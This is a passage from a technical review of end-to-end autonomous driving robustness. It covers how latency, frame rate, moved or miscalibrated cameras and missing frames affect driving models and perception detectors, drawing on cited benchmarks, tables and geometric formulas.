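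With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed 92% to 100% of the routes, depending on the image resolution and how the researchers had trained the network. At 150 milliseconds, collisions rose sharply and the completion rate began to fall. At 200 milliseconds, the car completed 0% to 8% of the routes and collided in 83% to 100% of runs.

When the delay was 100 milliseconds or more, Weng and Yun set the interval between commands equal to it. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the car was therefore acting on images between 200 and 400 milliseconds old. The experiment does not separate the effect of late commands from the effect of infrequent ones.

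Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, delayed the commands of their own end-to-end planner, also called SWIFT, on Bench2Drive. The simulation kept advancing under the earlier commands, and here too the delay set the interval between decisions. The results are averages over three random seeds:

| Injected delay | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 80.30 | 56.36% |
| 100 ms | 75.62 | 52.12% |
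| 500 ms | 50.24 | 16.67% |
| 1,000 ms | 11.32 | 0.91% |

SWIFT's own latency on this benchmark is 110 milliseconds, so the second row is closer than the headline score of 80.30 to what the planner would achieve in a moving car.

SWIFT appears to tolerate much more delay than Weng and Yun's network, partly because the two were measured differently. A driving score of 50 includes credit for partly completed routes, while the success rate had already fallen to one route in six. Bench2Drive's routes are also short, which leaves less time for errors to build up. In addition, SWIFT plans waypoints for the next four seconds and a separate controller follows them, whereas Weng and Yun's network outputs only the present command. SWIFT was not tested between 100 and 500 milliseconds, so its decline could be just as abrupt as the other network's.

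Huang and colleagues tested whether old images or old commands do more harm. In Bench2Drive, they gave the driving model SimLingo 500 milliseconds to produce each plan, although it needs about 600. The car held its last command whenever a plan was late, and it collided on 80% to 90% of routes. When they instead froze the camera images for random periods of up to one or three seconds, while the model kept planning with the car's current speed and position, collision rates stayed near normal. The two tests were not equally severe, however, because the freezes were occasional and the deadline applied throughout.

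ORION, however, needs 1,020 milliseconds. It missed the same deadline every time and the car never left the start, so a collision count alone would make this result look safe.

*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) also reports that lane keeping worsens nonlinearly. It simulated remote driving under six latency conditions with 30 runs each, using a deterministic controller and a fixed environment so that only latency varied. Three conditions delayed the video, and the two most severe ones delayed the commands too. In those two, the car was even less stable and more runs ended early. Because the command delay was added to the video delay, this result does not show that a command delay is worse than a video delay of the same length. In the equation above, only the sum of the two delays matters.

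### Frame rate and slow frames

Ji and colleagues ran UniAD on Bench2Drive at fixed rates from 1 to 30 frames per second and found no sharp threshold. The driving score rose from 32.85 at 1 frame per second to 37.55 at 10 and 40.63 at 24, then levelled off. Some of the small differences are probably noise, since the score was slightly higher at 1.67 frames per second than at 5. Comfort, the share of the drive with smooth motion, fell from 0.42 at 1 frame per second to 0.28 at 20, perhaps because the planner changed its path more often.

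UniAD lost only about a fifth of its best score at 1 frame per second, while SWIFT lost 86% with a one-second delay. UniAD's score had less room to fall because, at 40, the model was already failing many routes at its full frame rate. The routes it still completed may have been those that need no quick reaction.

Real inference times vary from frame to frame, and this variation harmed performance more than a low but steady rate did. With its measured inference times, UniAD averaged 2.31 frames per second and scored 30.69, which was below its score at a steady 1 frame per second. One cause was a routine that adjusts the planned path to avoid collisions. It takes more than 150 milliseconds and runs only when the model predicts that something will block the path, so the car was slowest to react when an obstacle was ahead. Removing the module that triggers this routine raised UniAD's score by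 17%.

Latency also changed the ranking of the models. VAD, which averaged 9.5 frames per second, scored 42.35 when the simulator waited for its output but 31.92 with its real inference times. TCP, a much lighter model, ran at 20 frames per second and kept a score of 42.63. VAD also drove much faster than TCP relative to the surrounding traffic, which Ji and colleagues think made it more sensitive to delay.

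### Tests in real cars

For their field test, Huang and colleagues required each model to finish its plan within 1.2 s of the newest image in 95% of cases. Five models then drove the van along a 143 m route with one right turn, at up to 4 m/s (14 km/h), with a safety driver at the controls.

| Model | Inference, median | Image to finished plan, 95th percentile | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|
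| LTF | 0.05 s | 0.77 s | 5 of 5 |
| Latent-WAM | 0.11 s | 0.88 s | 5 of 5 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 0.56 s | 1.01 s | 4 of 5 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.74 s | 1.20 s | 0 of 5 |
| DriveVA | 1.03 s | 1.58 s | 0 of 5 |

Counting only inference time, all five models meet the limit. ReCogDrive and DriveVA, the two models that never finished, miss it on the full measurement. They also had the highest scores of the five on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded driving.

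The match between the limit and the outcomes is weaker evidence than it looks. ReCogDrive missed the limit by 4 milliseconds, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot explain five failed trips. The models also differ in many ways besides speed.

Delaying a single model is a better test. With each plan delayed by an extra 0.5 or 1.0 s, LTF still completed all three trips at each setting. At 2.0 s, both trips ended when the safety driver took over. The steering was already jerky at 1.0 s, when the image used for the plan had a median age of 2.34 s.

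That age is slightly greater than the 2.26 s measured for DriveVA in an earlier, slower test, so delay alone probably does not explain why DriveVA failed every trip. Someone who did not know which controller was in use attributed four of DriveVA's seven takeovers in that earlier test to errors in the plan, two to outside causes and only one to an outdated command.

Low speed only partly explains why LTF could cope with seconds of delay when Weng and Yun's network failed at a fifth of a second. At 4 m/s, a car travels up to 9.4 m in 2.34 s. Images in the simulation were at most 0.4 s old, so the simulated car would have had to drive at 84 km/h to cover the same distance, which is unlikely in a town.

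The controller seems to matter more. The van's controller compared its actual position with the planned path every 10 milliseconds and corrected the steering, so only the plan was old. The simulated car held each command without correcting for deviation until the next one took effect. LTF's failure at 2.0 s may have a separate cause. Its plans covered four seconds, and the median age of the image behind the plan was then 3.88 s, so the van had often nearly reached the end of one plan before the next arrived.

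*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested a more extreme case, in which four general vision-language models, not built for driving, drove a Toyota Corolla around a 127 m course of cones in a car park. Each model could request camera images and send commands that set a steering angle, a speed between 0.5 and 3.5 m/s and a duration of 5 to 60 s. The car kept following the current command while the model worked out the next one, which often took seconds, and braked if the current command expired first.

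GPT-6 Astra was the only model to finish, on its second attempt. It took 4 minutes and 44 seconds to reach the finish area, averaging about 0.45 m/s along the course. That is below the lowest speed it could request, so the car probably stood still for part of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 got through 45% of the course at best, Grok 4.6 through 11% and GPT-5.6 Sol through 6%.

The models failed partly because they acted on old images, but they also misjudged which side of a row of cones the lane was on. Each model had at most three attempts within a single chat, and the models ran with different delays and possibly in different software setups. The results show that a general model can complete a slow course despite long delays, but not how much latency contributed to the failures.

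In an earlier version of the test, the models drew a path on the image. The car once moved 2.4 m while a model was planning, and the software then rejected a valid turn because the car was no longer near the start of the path. Shifting the path to the car's new position stopped the rejections but hid the delay. In the final version, every response includes the age of the image so that the model can account for it.

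### Smaller and faster models

The most direct way to shorten the delay is to compute less. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a model that takes 19.2 milliseconds per decision and scores 77.90 on Bench2Drive. SWIFT scores higher, at 80.30, but falls to 75.62 when tested with a delay close to its real latency. The smaller model might therefore drive better in real time, but nobody has yet tested the two under the same delay and on the same hardware.

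Ji and colleagues made the models they studied more than six times faster, while keeping accuracy near the original level, by removing modules, storing numbers at lower precision and merging operations on the graphics processor. But removing modules is risky. UniAD drove clearly worse without its motion prediction, and removing modules from VAD lowered its score by more than a third in most cases.

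Lowering the image resolution also saves time, because a convolutional network's computation grows with the number of pixels. Reducing the image's width and height to 75% leaves 56% of the pixels. In Weng and Yun's tests, this hardly affected lane keeping, but the car ran more red lights because traffic lights are small in the image. They then used full resolution only near traffic lights. With delays between 50 and 100 milliseconds, red-light violations fell from 42 at constant low resolution to 15, and the car still completed every route. Switching resolution this way required the exact locations of the lights, which a real car would have to get from a map.

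### Separate fast and slow paths

A large model can also run in the background while a smaller one drives. In SWIFT, a two-billion-parameter network trained to predict video updates its internal description of the scene once a second. A 0.3-billion-parameter network on a second graphics processor combines the latest finished description with current images to plan a path. On Bench2Drive, it plans every 0.1 s, using a description that is 1.0 to 1.9 s old.

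On NAVSIM, the split reduced latency from 927.6 to 198.4 milliseconds but required a second processor. The split version scored 94.0 to 94.2 out of 100, and a version that ran everything in sequence scored 93.9. NAVSIM does not penalise latency, so these scores do not measure how much the faster response improves driving. The collapse at an injected delay of 1,000 milliseconds suggests that the improvement is large.

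This design depends on the current images. Blocking them and leaving only the older description lowered the driving score on Bench2Drive by 10.8 points and cut success in emergency-braking scenarios from 88% to 62%.

DIVA, the system from *Beyond Planning*, puts the fast path further downstream. It stores the latest perception result and recomputes steering, throttle and brake 20 times a second from the car's current speed and rate of turn. Each recomputation takes 3.8 milliseconds. DIVA's driving score held up when perception ran at a low rate, but the same network's score fell sharply at 5 updates a second when it repeated its last commands between updates. The fast path can correct the car's own motion but cannot react to a pedestrian who appears after the stored perception result.

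Adding such a split to a finished model is harder. Huang and colleagues tried three software wrappers that let an existing model plan while the car keeps moving. Two failed before completing a route. The third covered 7% of the route length and collided on every route.

### Predicting the state at the time of action

If the delay is known, a model can learn to plan for the moment when its output takes effect. In SWIFT, the background network learns to predict the next two seconds of video during training. On NAVSIM, an update takes 0.76 s and remains in use for another second, so the prediction has to cover 1.76 s. Shortening the training horizon to one second lowered the score by 0.8 points for descriptions 1.0 s old and by 1.7 points for those 1.5 s old. Lengthening it to four seconds lowered the score by 0.5 and 1.2 points, respectively.

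This training adds no computation while the car is driving, because SWIFT does not generate the predicted video. A version that did generate it before planning had twice the L2 error on nuScenes, 1.07 m compared with 0.53 m. A model trained for a known delay can do worse when the delay changes. SWIFT's score on NAVSIM fell from 90.9 to 89.4 when the description was 2.0 s old, which is outside the schedule it was trained for.

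Prediction works for movements that continue, such as a car crossing a junction at constant speed. It cannot supply information that was not available when the sensors captured their data. If a child runs out from behind a van during the delay, the autonomous car can respond only after it has captured and processed a new image.

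## Moved and miscalibrated cameras

Moving or rotating a camera affects everything it sees, including the road surface. Late data, by contrast, displace only moving objects once the system has corrected for the car's own motion.

There are two cases. Suppose a model learned from cameras in position A, and the cameras are now in position B.

- **Viewpoint change:** the model receives images from B and the extrinsics for B. This happens when a manufacturer trains a model on SUVs and then installs it in a small car with correctly calibrated cameras.
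- **Calibration error:** the model receives images from B but the extrinsics for A. This happens when a pothole knocks a camera out of alignment and nobody recalibrates it.

After a viewpoint change, the model still has all the information it needs to place objects correctly, so if it fails, it has learned something that holds only for the old camera positions. After a calibration error, one of the inputs is false, so even a model that does the geometry perfectly will put objects in the wrong place unless it can work out the true camera position from the images.

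### How image features get a position

A pixel gives a direction but no distance. Driving models connect pixels to positions on the road in three main ways.

**Predicted depth.** Models such as the detector BEVDet estimate how far away the content of each pixel is and compute a 3D position p from that depth. Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, write this step as

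p = R · (K⁻¹ · (u, v, 1) · D) + d

Here u and v are the pixel coordinates, D is the estimated depth, and K contains the camera's focal length and image centre. The camera's extrinsics are its orientation R and position d. After a viewpoint change, the formula still holds, but D may be wrong. For example, a network can learn that a car whose wheels appear low in the image is close, but how close depends on the camera's height and pitch. If there is a calibration error, R or d is wrong, so p is wrong even if D is correct.

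**Projected reference points.** BEVFormer projects fixed points above each cell of its map into the images. DETR3D projects points that move as the network refines its estimate of where the objects are. After a viewpoint change, the points still land on the right parts of the image, though the objects there look different from the new angle. After a calibration error, they land on the wrong pixels. In an image 1,600 pixels wide with a 70-degree field of view, a one-degree rotation error moves them by about 20 pixels near the centre.

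**3D positional embeddings.** The detector PETR and the planner World4Drive turn 3D positions into vectors, called embeddings, and add them to the image features. The design doesn't specify how the network should use these embeddings, so the network has to learn this from its training data. After a viewpoint change, the embeddings are correct but may be unlike any in that data. A calibration error instead produces embeddings that resemble the training data but encode the wrong 3D positions.

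### One degree of pitch

On flat ground, a camera at height h sees a point at distance x at an angle θ below the horizon, where

x = h / tan θ

From a camera 1.5 m high, a point 30 m away lies 2.9 degrees below the horizon. If the camera tilts up by one degree and the system doesn't correct for the tilt, the point appears to lie 3.9 degrees below the horizon and the formula gives a distance of 22 m. If it tilts down by one degree instead, the angle appears to be only 1.9 degrees and the formula gives 46 m.

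| True distance | Estimate, camera tilted up 1° | Estimate, camera tilted down 1° |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8.9 m | 11.3 m |
| 30 m | 22 m | 46 m |
| 60 m | 35 m | 199 m |

For small tilts, the error is roughly x²/h times the tilt in radians, so it quadruples when the distance doubles. A downward tilt is more dangerous because it makes obstacles seem further away than they are. Beyond 86 m, a one-degree downward tilt puts the point at or above the assumed horizon, so the formula gives no distance.

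An error in height is milder because it changes all distances by the same factor. If the system is calibrated for a camera height of 1.5 m but the camera is at 2.5 m, it estimates that a point 30 m away is 18 m away.

Few networks compute distance this way explicitly, but they can learn the same relation from images. The more a network relies on this relation, the more a pitch error affects its distance estimates. If a network got the correct depth from another cue, such as the size of a car, a one-degree error would move a point at 30 m up or down by about half a metre and hardly change its distance. A network that learned the relation for one camera position and ignores the extrinsics would make the errors in the table even if the change in pitch were reported correctly.

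### First measurements in simulation

In 2023, researchers measured how viewpoint changes affect bird's-eye-view (BEV) segmentation, the task of marking which parts of a top-down map contain vehicles or road. They used the CARLA simulator because it can render the same kind of scene from any camera position. They rotated a single front camera by up to 20 degrees in pitch and yaw and raised it by up to 76 cm. At each position, they compared a model trained on the original view with one trained on the new view.

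Even small changes lowered accuracy. Reducing the pitch by 10 degrees cut the overlap between predicted and true areas by 17% for Cross-View Transformers (CVT), a model that receives the extrinsics as one more learned feature. Lift-Splat-Shoot (LSS), which predicts depth, tolerated changes in height fairly well because it adds up all features in a vertical column, so a feature placed too high or too low still ends up in the right cell. When the camera's yaw changed, LSS produced maps rotated by the same angle. Rotating them back reduced the error, but there was no similarly simple correction for changes in pitch or height.

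CVT had learned to ignore the extrinsics because they were identical for every training image. Its errors after a camera change therefore came only from the unfamiliar images. When the researchers trained CVT on real recordings, in which the calibration varied slightly, it used the extrinsics but still performed poorly with other camera positions.

### From an SUV to a small car

*Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz et al., 2025) tested complete sets of six cameras. The researchers recorded the same drives in CARLA with cameras placed as on an SUV and as on a subcompact car. The subcompact's cameras were 50 cm lower, and its front and rear cameras were 90 cm closer together. CARLA generated both sets of images directly, and the detectors received the correct extrinsics. The table gives mAP on the subcompact's images. "Rendered views" are SUV recordings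 that the researchers converted to the subcompact's camera positions for training.

| Detector | How it places features | Trained on subcompact | Trained on SUV | Trained on rendered views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | Projected points, fixed map | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |
| BEVFormer-S (no history) | Projected points, fixed map | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| BEVDet | Predicted depth | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
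| DETR3D | Projected points, moving | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| PETR | 3D embeddings | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| StreamPETR | 3D embeddings, with history | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |

The two detectors with 3D embeddings lost about two thirds of their mAP, while the BEVFormer variants lost less than a fifth. The losses were about as large when Embacher and colleagues trained on the subcompact and tested on the SUV, so the lower viewpoint is not the main problem. It does hide more objects and make detection somewhat harder for all six detectors.

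They suggest that BEVFormer does well because its map cells stay at fixed positions in space. DETR3D and PETR start from guesses about objects and shift them in learned steps, which may have adapted to one set of cameras. The experiment does not test this explanation directly. DETR3D and BEVFormer used the same image resolution, so resolution does not explain the difference between them.

Using earlier frames did not help either. StreamPETR, which carries over object information from them, lost even more performance than PETR. Earlier frames come from the same moved cameras, so they repeat the unfamiliar geometry instead of correcting it.

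### Fire trucks and sports cars

Real fleets differ in more than camera position. In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) rendered identical CARLA scenes with 14 camera arrangements for an SUV, a sports car, a fire truck and a heavy goods vehicle. The arrangements have 4 to 10 cameras and fields of view from 65 to 120 degrees. The researchers trained BEVDet, PETR, Fast-BEV and a camera-only version of BEVFusion on one arrangement at a time and tested them on the others.

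BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR failed almost completely when the field of view differed from the one in training. Training on a vehicle with a more varied set of cameras helped BEVDet and BEVFusion on other vehicles. Mixing data from six camera arrangements, without increasing the total amount, did not solve the problem. On three new arrangements, BEVFusion's mAP was still 38%, 48% and 71% below that of a version trained on the same arrangement.

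A manufacturer would like to know in advance which vehicles will cause trouble. Bader and colleagues therefore define a distance between two camera arrangements A and B. They match each camera of one arrangement with a similar camera of the other and compute a cost for each pair:

cost = λ_t · difference in position + λ_r · difference in orientation + λ_f · difference in field of view

distance = α · average cost + (1 − α) · |N_A − N_B| / max(N_A, N_B)

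N_A and N_B are the numbers of cameras. The researchers fitted the weights for each detector on variants of one SUV arrangement, then ranked the other vehicles by distance. This ranking agreed well with the ranking by lost mAP for three of the four detectors, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, but poorly for Fast-BEV, with a correlation of 0.10.

They conclude from the fitted weights that camera position matters most. That does not follow, because the weights multiply quantities in different units. If position is in metres and field of view in degrees, as the formulas suggest, a half-metre shift adds 1.2 to BEVDet's cost, while a 25-degree change in field of view adds 5.7. In their own check, leaving out field of view lowered BEVDet's correlation from 0.72 to 0.33, while leaving out position made almost no difference. The reverse was true for PETR, whose correlation fell from 0.80 to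 0.22 without position.

The test isolates geometry well, but the detectors were weak. The best one averaged an mAP of only 16.3 even on the camera arrangement it was trained on, so the relative losses may not hold for stronger models.

### Planned paths from new viewpoints

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for *VR-Drive* to test how a new camera viewpoint affects a planned path. The source dataset, nuScenes, has only one camera arrangement, so they reconstructed each test drive as a 3D scene and rendered images from new viewpoints. This took more than eight hours per drive on one graphics processor. They discarded 4 of the 150 drives because of poor image quality.

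The benchmark has five viewpoint changes: the cameras are pitched by +5 or −10 degrees, raised by 1.0 m, lowered by 0.7 m, or moved 1.0 m lengthwise (labelled "depth"). All the models except VR-Drive, the researchers' own, were trained only on the original nuScenes images. Hashimoto and colleagues later added World4Drive, a planner that learns mostly without human labels, and their own extension of it. Each table cell gives the average L2 error in metres, then the collision rate.

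| Cameras | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive | VR-Drive | World4Drive | World4Drive, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 / 0.08% | 0.57 / 0.08% | 0.60 / 0.06% | 0.48 / 0.26% | 0.49 / 0.32% |
| Pitch +5° | 0.66 / 0.15% | 0.67 / 0.11% | 0.60 / 0.06% | 0.83 / 0.48% | 0.54 / 0.30% |
| Pitch −10° | 0.96 / 0.23% | 0.96 / 0.24% | 0.70 / 0.11% | 0.64 / 0.36% | 0.69 / 0.21% |
| 1.0 m higher | 0.87 / 0.54% | 1.46 / 0.81% | 0.69 / 0.11% | 1.06 / 1.29% | 0.63 / 0.42% |
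| 0.7 m lower | 1.01 / 0.30% | 1.21 / 0.20% | 0.69 / 0.14% | 5.01 / 5.44% | 0.90 / 0.46% |
| 1.0 m lengthwise | 1.27 / 0.31% | 1.57 / 0.41% | 0.72 / 0.13% | 7.10 / 6.40% | 6.61 / 5.21% |

VR-Drive's L2 error (its distance from the human path) rose least under all five changes, although the extended World4Drive had a slightly lower error under three of them. Of the five planners, the original World4Drive had the lowest error with the original cameras and the highest with cameras that were lowered or moved lengthwise. Accuracy in the usual test therefore doesn't show how well a planner will do on another vehicle. An unchanged score doesn't prove robustness either, because a planner that uses no images had the same error at every viewpoint.

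The size of the change in degrees or metres is also a poor predictor of how much the error grows. Tilting the cameras by 10 degrees would ruin distance estimates that assume flat ground, but it raised World4Drive's error by only 0.16 m. Moving the cameras 1 m lengthwise raised the error by 6.62 m, although it shifts distances along the road by only 1 m.

### Could the rendered images be to blame?

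The original images in this benchmark are photographs and all the others are renderings, so blurred edges or distorted cars could cause some of the measured performance loss. Testing the models on renderings of the original viewpoint, made the same way, would show how much, but the benchmark's main results don't include this test.

Embacher and colleagues provide indirect evidence. When they trained and tested detectors on rendered images from the same viewpoint, mAP was on average 5.1 points lower than with the simulator's own images. Changing the vehicle lowered mAP by 19.6 points. However, unlike most planners in the VR-Drive benchmark, these detectors had seen rendered images in training and may have adapted to the flaws in them.

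They also did the reverse, training on rendered images and testing on original ones from the same SUV viewpoint. Five detectors scored 4 to 6 points lower than when trained on original images, but BEVDet fell from 44.2 to 24.6. Rendering alone lowered BEVDet's score as much as moving the cameras did. This may also be why training on rendered views improved its score on the subcompact by only 0.1 points.

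In the planning benchmark, rendering itself can't explain much of the loss, because the +5 degree images are also rendered and raised SparseDrive's error by only 0.05 m. But larger camera movements can expose surfaces that the original cameras did not capture, so the resulting images may contain more artefacts. VR-Drive may have an advantage here because it was trained on rendered images, though from a different renderer. The share of the loss due to artefacts is unknown for most of the planners.

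### Where the extended World4Drive fails

Hashimoto and colleagues found a way to separate the possible causes for one planner and one viewpoint change. Their extension of World4Drive uses DA3, a large pretrained network, to estimate depth from the images. It computes a 3D position for every pixel with the formula for p above, turns the position into an embedding, and adds that embedding to the image features. It also feeds some of DA3's internal features into the planner.

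With the cameras moved 1 m lengthwise, the rendered images were left unchanged, but the embeddings were computed from the extrinsics used in training.

| Cameras given their old extrinsics | L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.61 m | 5.21% |
| Front and rear | 5.62 m | 4.81% |
| Four side cameras | 1.30 m | 0.30% |
| All six | 0.51 m | 0.29% |

The planner failed with the correct extrinsics, but with false extrinsics for all six cameras it did almost as well as with the original images, where its error was 0.49 m. The experiment turned a viewpoint change into a calibration error of 1 m, which the planner handled much more easily.

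The images still came from the moved cameras and still contained any rendering artefacts, so neither the new perspective nor the artefacts can explain an error of more than six metres. The problem lies in the layers that use the embeddings. The cameras were always in the same places during training, so these layers never had to learn what a common shift in all positions means. They came to depend on the usual values, whereas CVT had learned to ignore its constant extrinsics.

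Better depth estimates alone do not make World4Drive robust to moved cameras. When Hashimoto and colleagues replaced only its depth network with DA3, the error with raised cameras grew from 1.06 to 4.58 m. DA3's internal features did help with changes in pitch and height. Adding them to the original World4Drive cut the error with lowered cameras from 5.01 to 0.78 m.

Giving a model its old extrinsics diagnoses the problem but does not fix it, because the planner's internal positions for other road users are then off by a metre. An L2 error averaged over ordinary driving may not reveal this. The researchers did not repeat the test for the other viewpoint changes, or for SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, whose errors may have other causes. Still, the same weakness probably affects detectors too. PETR, which also relies on 3D embeddings, lost most of its mAP on images that CARLA had rendered directly,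 without the artefacts of a reconstructed scene.

### Training on many viewpoints

If constant extrinsics are the problem, varying them during training should help. Collecting labelled drives with many camera arrangements is expensive, so VR-Drive renders its own training views. It estimates depth from the six images and represents the scene as many coloured, partly transparent blobs, known as 3D Gaussians. Their positions come from the depth estimates, and a small network predicts their size, orientation, colour and opacity. Building this representation takes one pass through the network instead of hours of optimisation per drive, so the model can render new views while it trains.

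For each training example, the software draws a random camera pitch, height and lengthwise position and renders the images from there. The perception and planning layers receive either the original or the rendered view, with the correct extrinsics. The human driver's path and the positions of other cars are the same in both, so the rendered view needs no new labels.

Two further components push the model towards features that stay the same across viewpoints. One is a memory of object features from earlier frames, seen from various camera positions, which the model combines with the features of the current frame. The other is a second training loss, which penalises the squared difference between the image features of the same confidently detected object in the original and rendered views. This loss adjusts only the features from the rendered view, so flaws in the rendering do not degrade the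 features learned from real images.

Cho and colleagues removed these parts to see what each contributes. Without any of them, the average L2 error over the five new viewpoints was 0.91 m. Learning to reconstruct the scene, without planning from the rendered images, only reduced it to 0.90 m. Planning from the rendered images reduced it to 0.79 m, and the complete method reached 0.68 m. The collision rate fell from 0.30% to 0.11%.

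The researchers describe the test viewpoints as unseen, but the training range covered all of them. In training, pitch varied from −10 to +5 degrees, height from −0.7 to +1.0 m and lengthwise position from −0.2 to +1.0 m. When the researchers narrowed the range to exclude all the test positions, the L2 error rose from 0.68 m to 0.82 m, closer to the 0.91 m measured without VR-Drive. The collision rate stayed low, at 0.13%. VR-Drive therefore handles camera positions within its training range well, but only partly compensates for those beyond it. Widening the range beyond the test positions did not improve the scores.

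A closed-loop test in CARLA gave similar results. The version without the new parts dropped from a driving score of 76.5 with the original cameras to an average of 48.3 with the moved ones, while VR-Drive's score rose from 84.0 to 88.3. That gain is probably noise, since moving the cameras is unlikely to make driving easier and the test used only a fifth of a standard set of short routes. TCP, the light model that coped well with latency, scored 92.7 with its original camera, 91.1 with the camera moved lengthwise and 0 with it lowered by 0.7 m.

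### When the extrinsics are wrong

All this training assumes the extrinsics are correct. Cho and colleagues name calibration errors as a limitation of VR-Drive and leave them to future work.

Li, Wang and colleagues had already tested BEVFormer in 2022 with random errors in its extrinsics. Embacher and colleagues say those results agree with their own finding that BEVFormer is comparatively robust. This is probably because it learns small offsets around each projected point, which can still reach the right object if the point is a few pixels off.

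This tolerance has limits. *NCGR* (2026) points out that BEVFormer's learned offsets are not designed to correct points that are themselves displaced. The network computes the offsets without information about the size of the calibration error. *NCGR* adds a correction for displaced points and reports better detection than BEVFormer when several cameras have severe calibration errors, and similar results when the extrinsics are correct.

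One alternative is to estimate the camera's true position and replace the false extrinsics. *NCGR* notes that such methods usually need data from a second sensor, such as LiDAR, or a separate calibration step. Other designs depend less on exact extrinsics, for example by describing positions relative to each camera. But placing an object consistently relative to the car across cameras still requires some knowledge of how they are mounted.

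Roadside cameras have the same problem. *RECO* (2026) observes that most roadside detectors treat extrinsics as fixed, although cameras drift after installation. Some recent designs make the conversion to a top-down map less sensitive to calibration noise, but they still start from the nominal extrinsics. *RECO* proposes a correction that varies with distance. This fits the flat-ground example, where the same small tilt moves a point at 10 m by about a metre and a point at 60 m by tens of metres.

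### Searching for the worst shift

Tests with random calibration errors may miss the most harmful combinations. In *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird’s Eye View Detection* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues searched for the worst way to stretch and shift the images of all six cameras by up to 10% of their size. The detectors kept using the old camera parameters, so the effect resembles a calibration error.

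The search needs only the detector's output. Since mAP changes in jumps, the researchers instead maximise a smoother quantity, which adds up over all real objects:

Σ min(distance to the nearest predicted box of the same class, τ)

Here τ is the greatest distance at which a box still counts as a match. Each of the six images has two scaling and two shifting values, which makes 24 parameters. The algorithm divides the parameter space into regions, tests the centre of each and splits the most promising ones into thirds. It runs up to 2,500 tests per frame.

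On a small part of nuScenes, the mAP of the best detector, PolarFormer, fell from 42.9 to 11.9. DETR3D fell from 31.3 to 12.9 and BEVDet from 30.0 to 0. BEVDet also dropped to 0 under the worst colour changes and the worst motion blur, so a software problem seems possible. Wang and colleagues suggest that the image changes used to train BEVDet made it less reliable.

The search found worse changes than random sampling did, but the difference was sometimes small. One version of PETR detected 36.4 objects per frame in the unaltered images, 10.8 under the worst of up to 2,000 random changes and 7.2 under the worst change from the search, so random sampling was enough to cause most of the drop.

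These errors are sizeable. In a 1,600 × 900 image with a 70-degree field of view, a 10% shift is equivalent to turning the camera about 8 degrees sideways or 4.5 degrees up or down. The search could also move each camera in a different direction and change these movements from one frame to the next, whereas a bent bracket would shift the camera the same way in every frame.

A test on all 150 validation drives came closer to a real fault. The researchers searched for the worst change at the start and in the middle of each drive and kept it fixed for about the next ten seconds. The mAP of the small version of BEVFormer without history fell from 13.2 to 0.6, compared with 11.2 for the worst of five random changes per frame. With history, it fell from 37.0 to 18.1. A fixed shift can thus impair detection over many frames, and only a formal guarantee could rule out a worse one. The smallest geometric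 change they tested was 4% of the image size, or about 3 degrees sideways, so it remains open whether a shift of one or two degrees, which is more typical of a loose camera, could be equally harmful.

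## Missing frames, missing cameras and hidden objects

A late or badly aimed image still contains information about the road, but that information is missing altogether when a frame never arrives, a camera fails, or something blocks the view of another road user. The model can then use only earlier frames, its other sensors and what it has learned about how roads generally look.

| What is lost | What the model can still infer | What it cannot recover |
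|---|---|---|
| One frame | Positions of parked cars, and of moving cars that keep their speed | Anyone who has appeared or braked since the last frame |
| One camera | Objects that a neighbouring camera also covers or that another camera saw earlier, and shapes measured by LiDAR | Brake lights, signals and colours that only this camera could see |
| Sight of part of an object | Often its class and position, from the visible part | Details of the hidden part, such as which way a pedestrian's legs are moving |
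| Sight of a whole object | Its likely position, if the model saw it before | Whether anyone is there, if the model never saw them |

### How models carry features forward

BEVFormer keeps its previous top-down map, shifts it by the car's own movement and merges it with features from the new images. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 m in a second, so the features of a parked van 30 m ahead have to move to 16.1 m ahead one second later. If a bus then hides the van, the shifted features still mark its position.

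In a simplified form, the merging step is

memory = (1 − g) · shifted old memory + g · new features

where g, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the new frame. Real networks choose the weights separately for each place on the map, but the formula shows why memory can both help and harm. Suppose the camera delivers black images and the model treats them as normal. After k black frames, the share of the memory that comes from good images is (1 − g)^k. With g = 0.5, only 6% is left after four frames. With g = 0.2, 41% is left, so the model remembers the van for longer. But a corrupted frame then also lasts longer. Four frames after the camera recovers, one bad frame still makes up 8% of the memory with g = 0.2 and 3% with g = 0.5.

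If the system detects that a frame is missing, it can set g to 0 for that step and keep the old memory. This works for the van but not for a cyclist riding at 5 m/s, whose stored position will be off by 5 m after one second unless the model also predicts her movement.

### Removing frames and cameras from nuScenes

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, measured how much such losses matter. Their benchmark, RoboBEV, covers 33 models, of which 30 use only cameras and three combine cameras with LiDAR. It applies eight corruptions to the nuScenes validation images, each at three severities. Six of them change how the images look (brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur and reduced colour depth). The other two remove images:

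- **Camera Crash** switches off two, four or five of the six cameras.
- **Frame Lost** drops frames at random, with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6.

The table gives the nuScenes detection score (NDS) in percent, averaged over the three severities. The SOLOFusion values are calculated from its clean scores and the share of the score it kept.

| Detector | Use of earlier frames | Clean | Camera Crash | Frame Lost |
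|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | None | 42.2 | 28.6 | 26.0 |
| PETR | None | 45.5 | 29.2 | 27.9 |
| BEVFormer | Previous map | 51.7 | 31.5 | 30.2 |
| SOLOFusion, short | A few recent frames | 39.1 | 25.4 | 21.9 |
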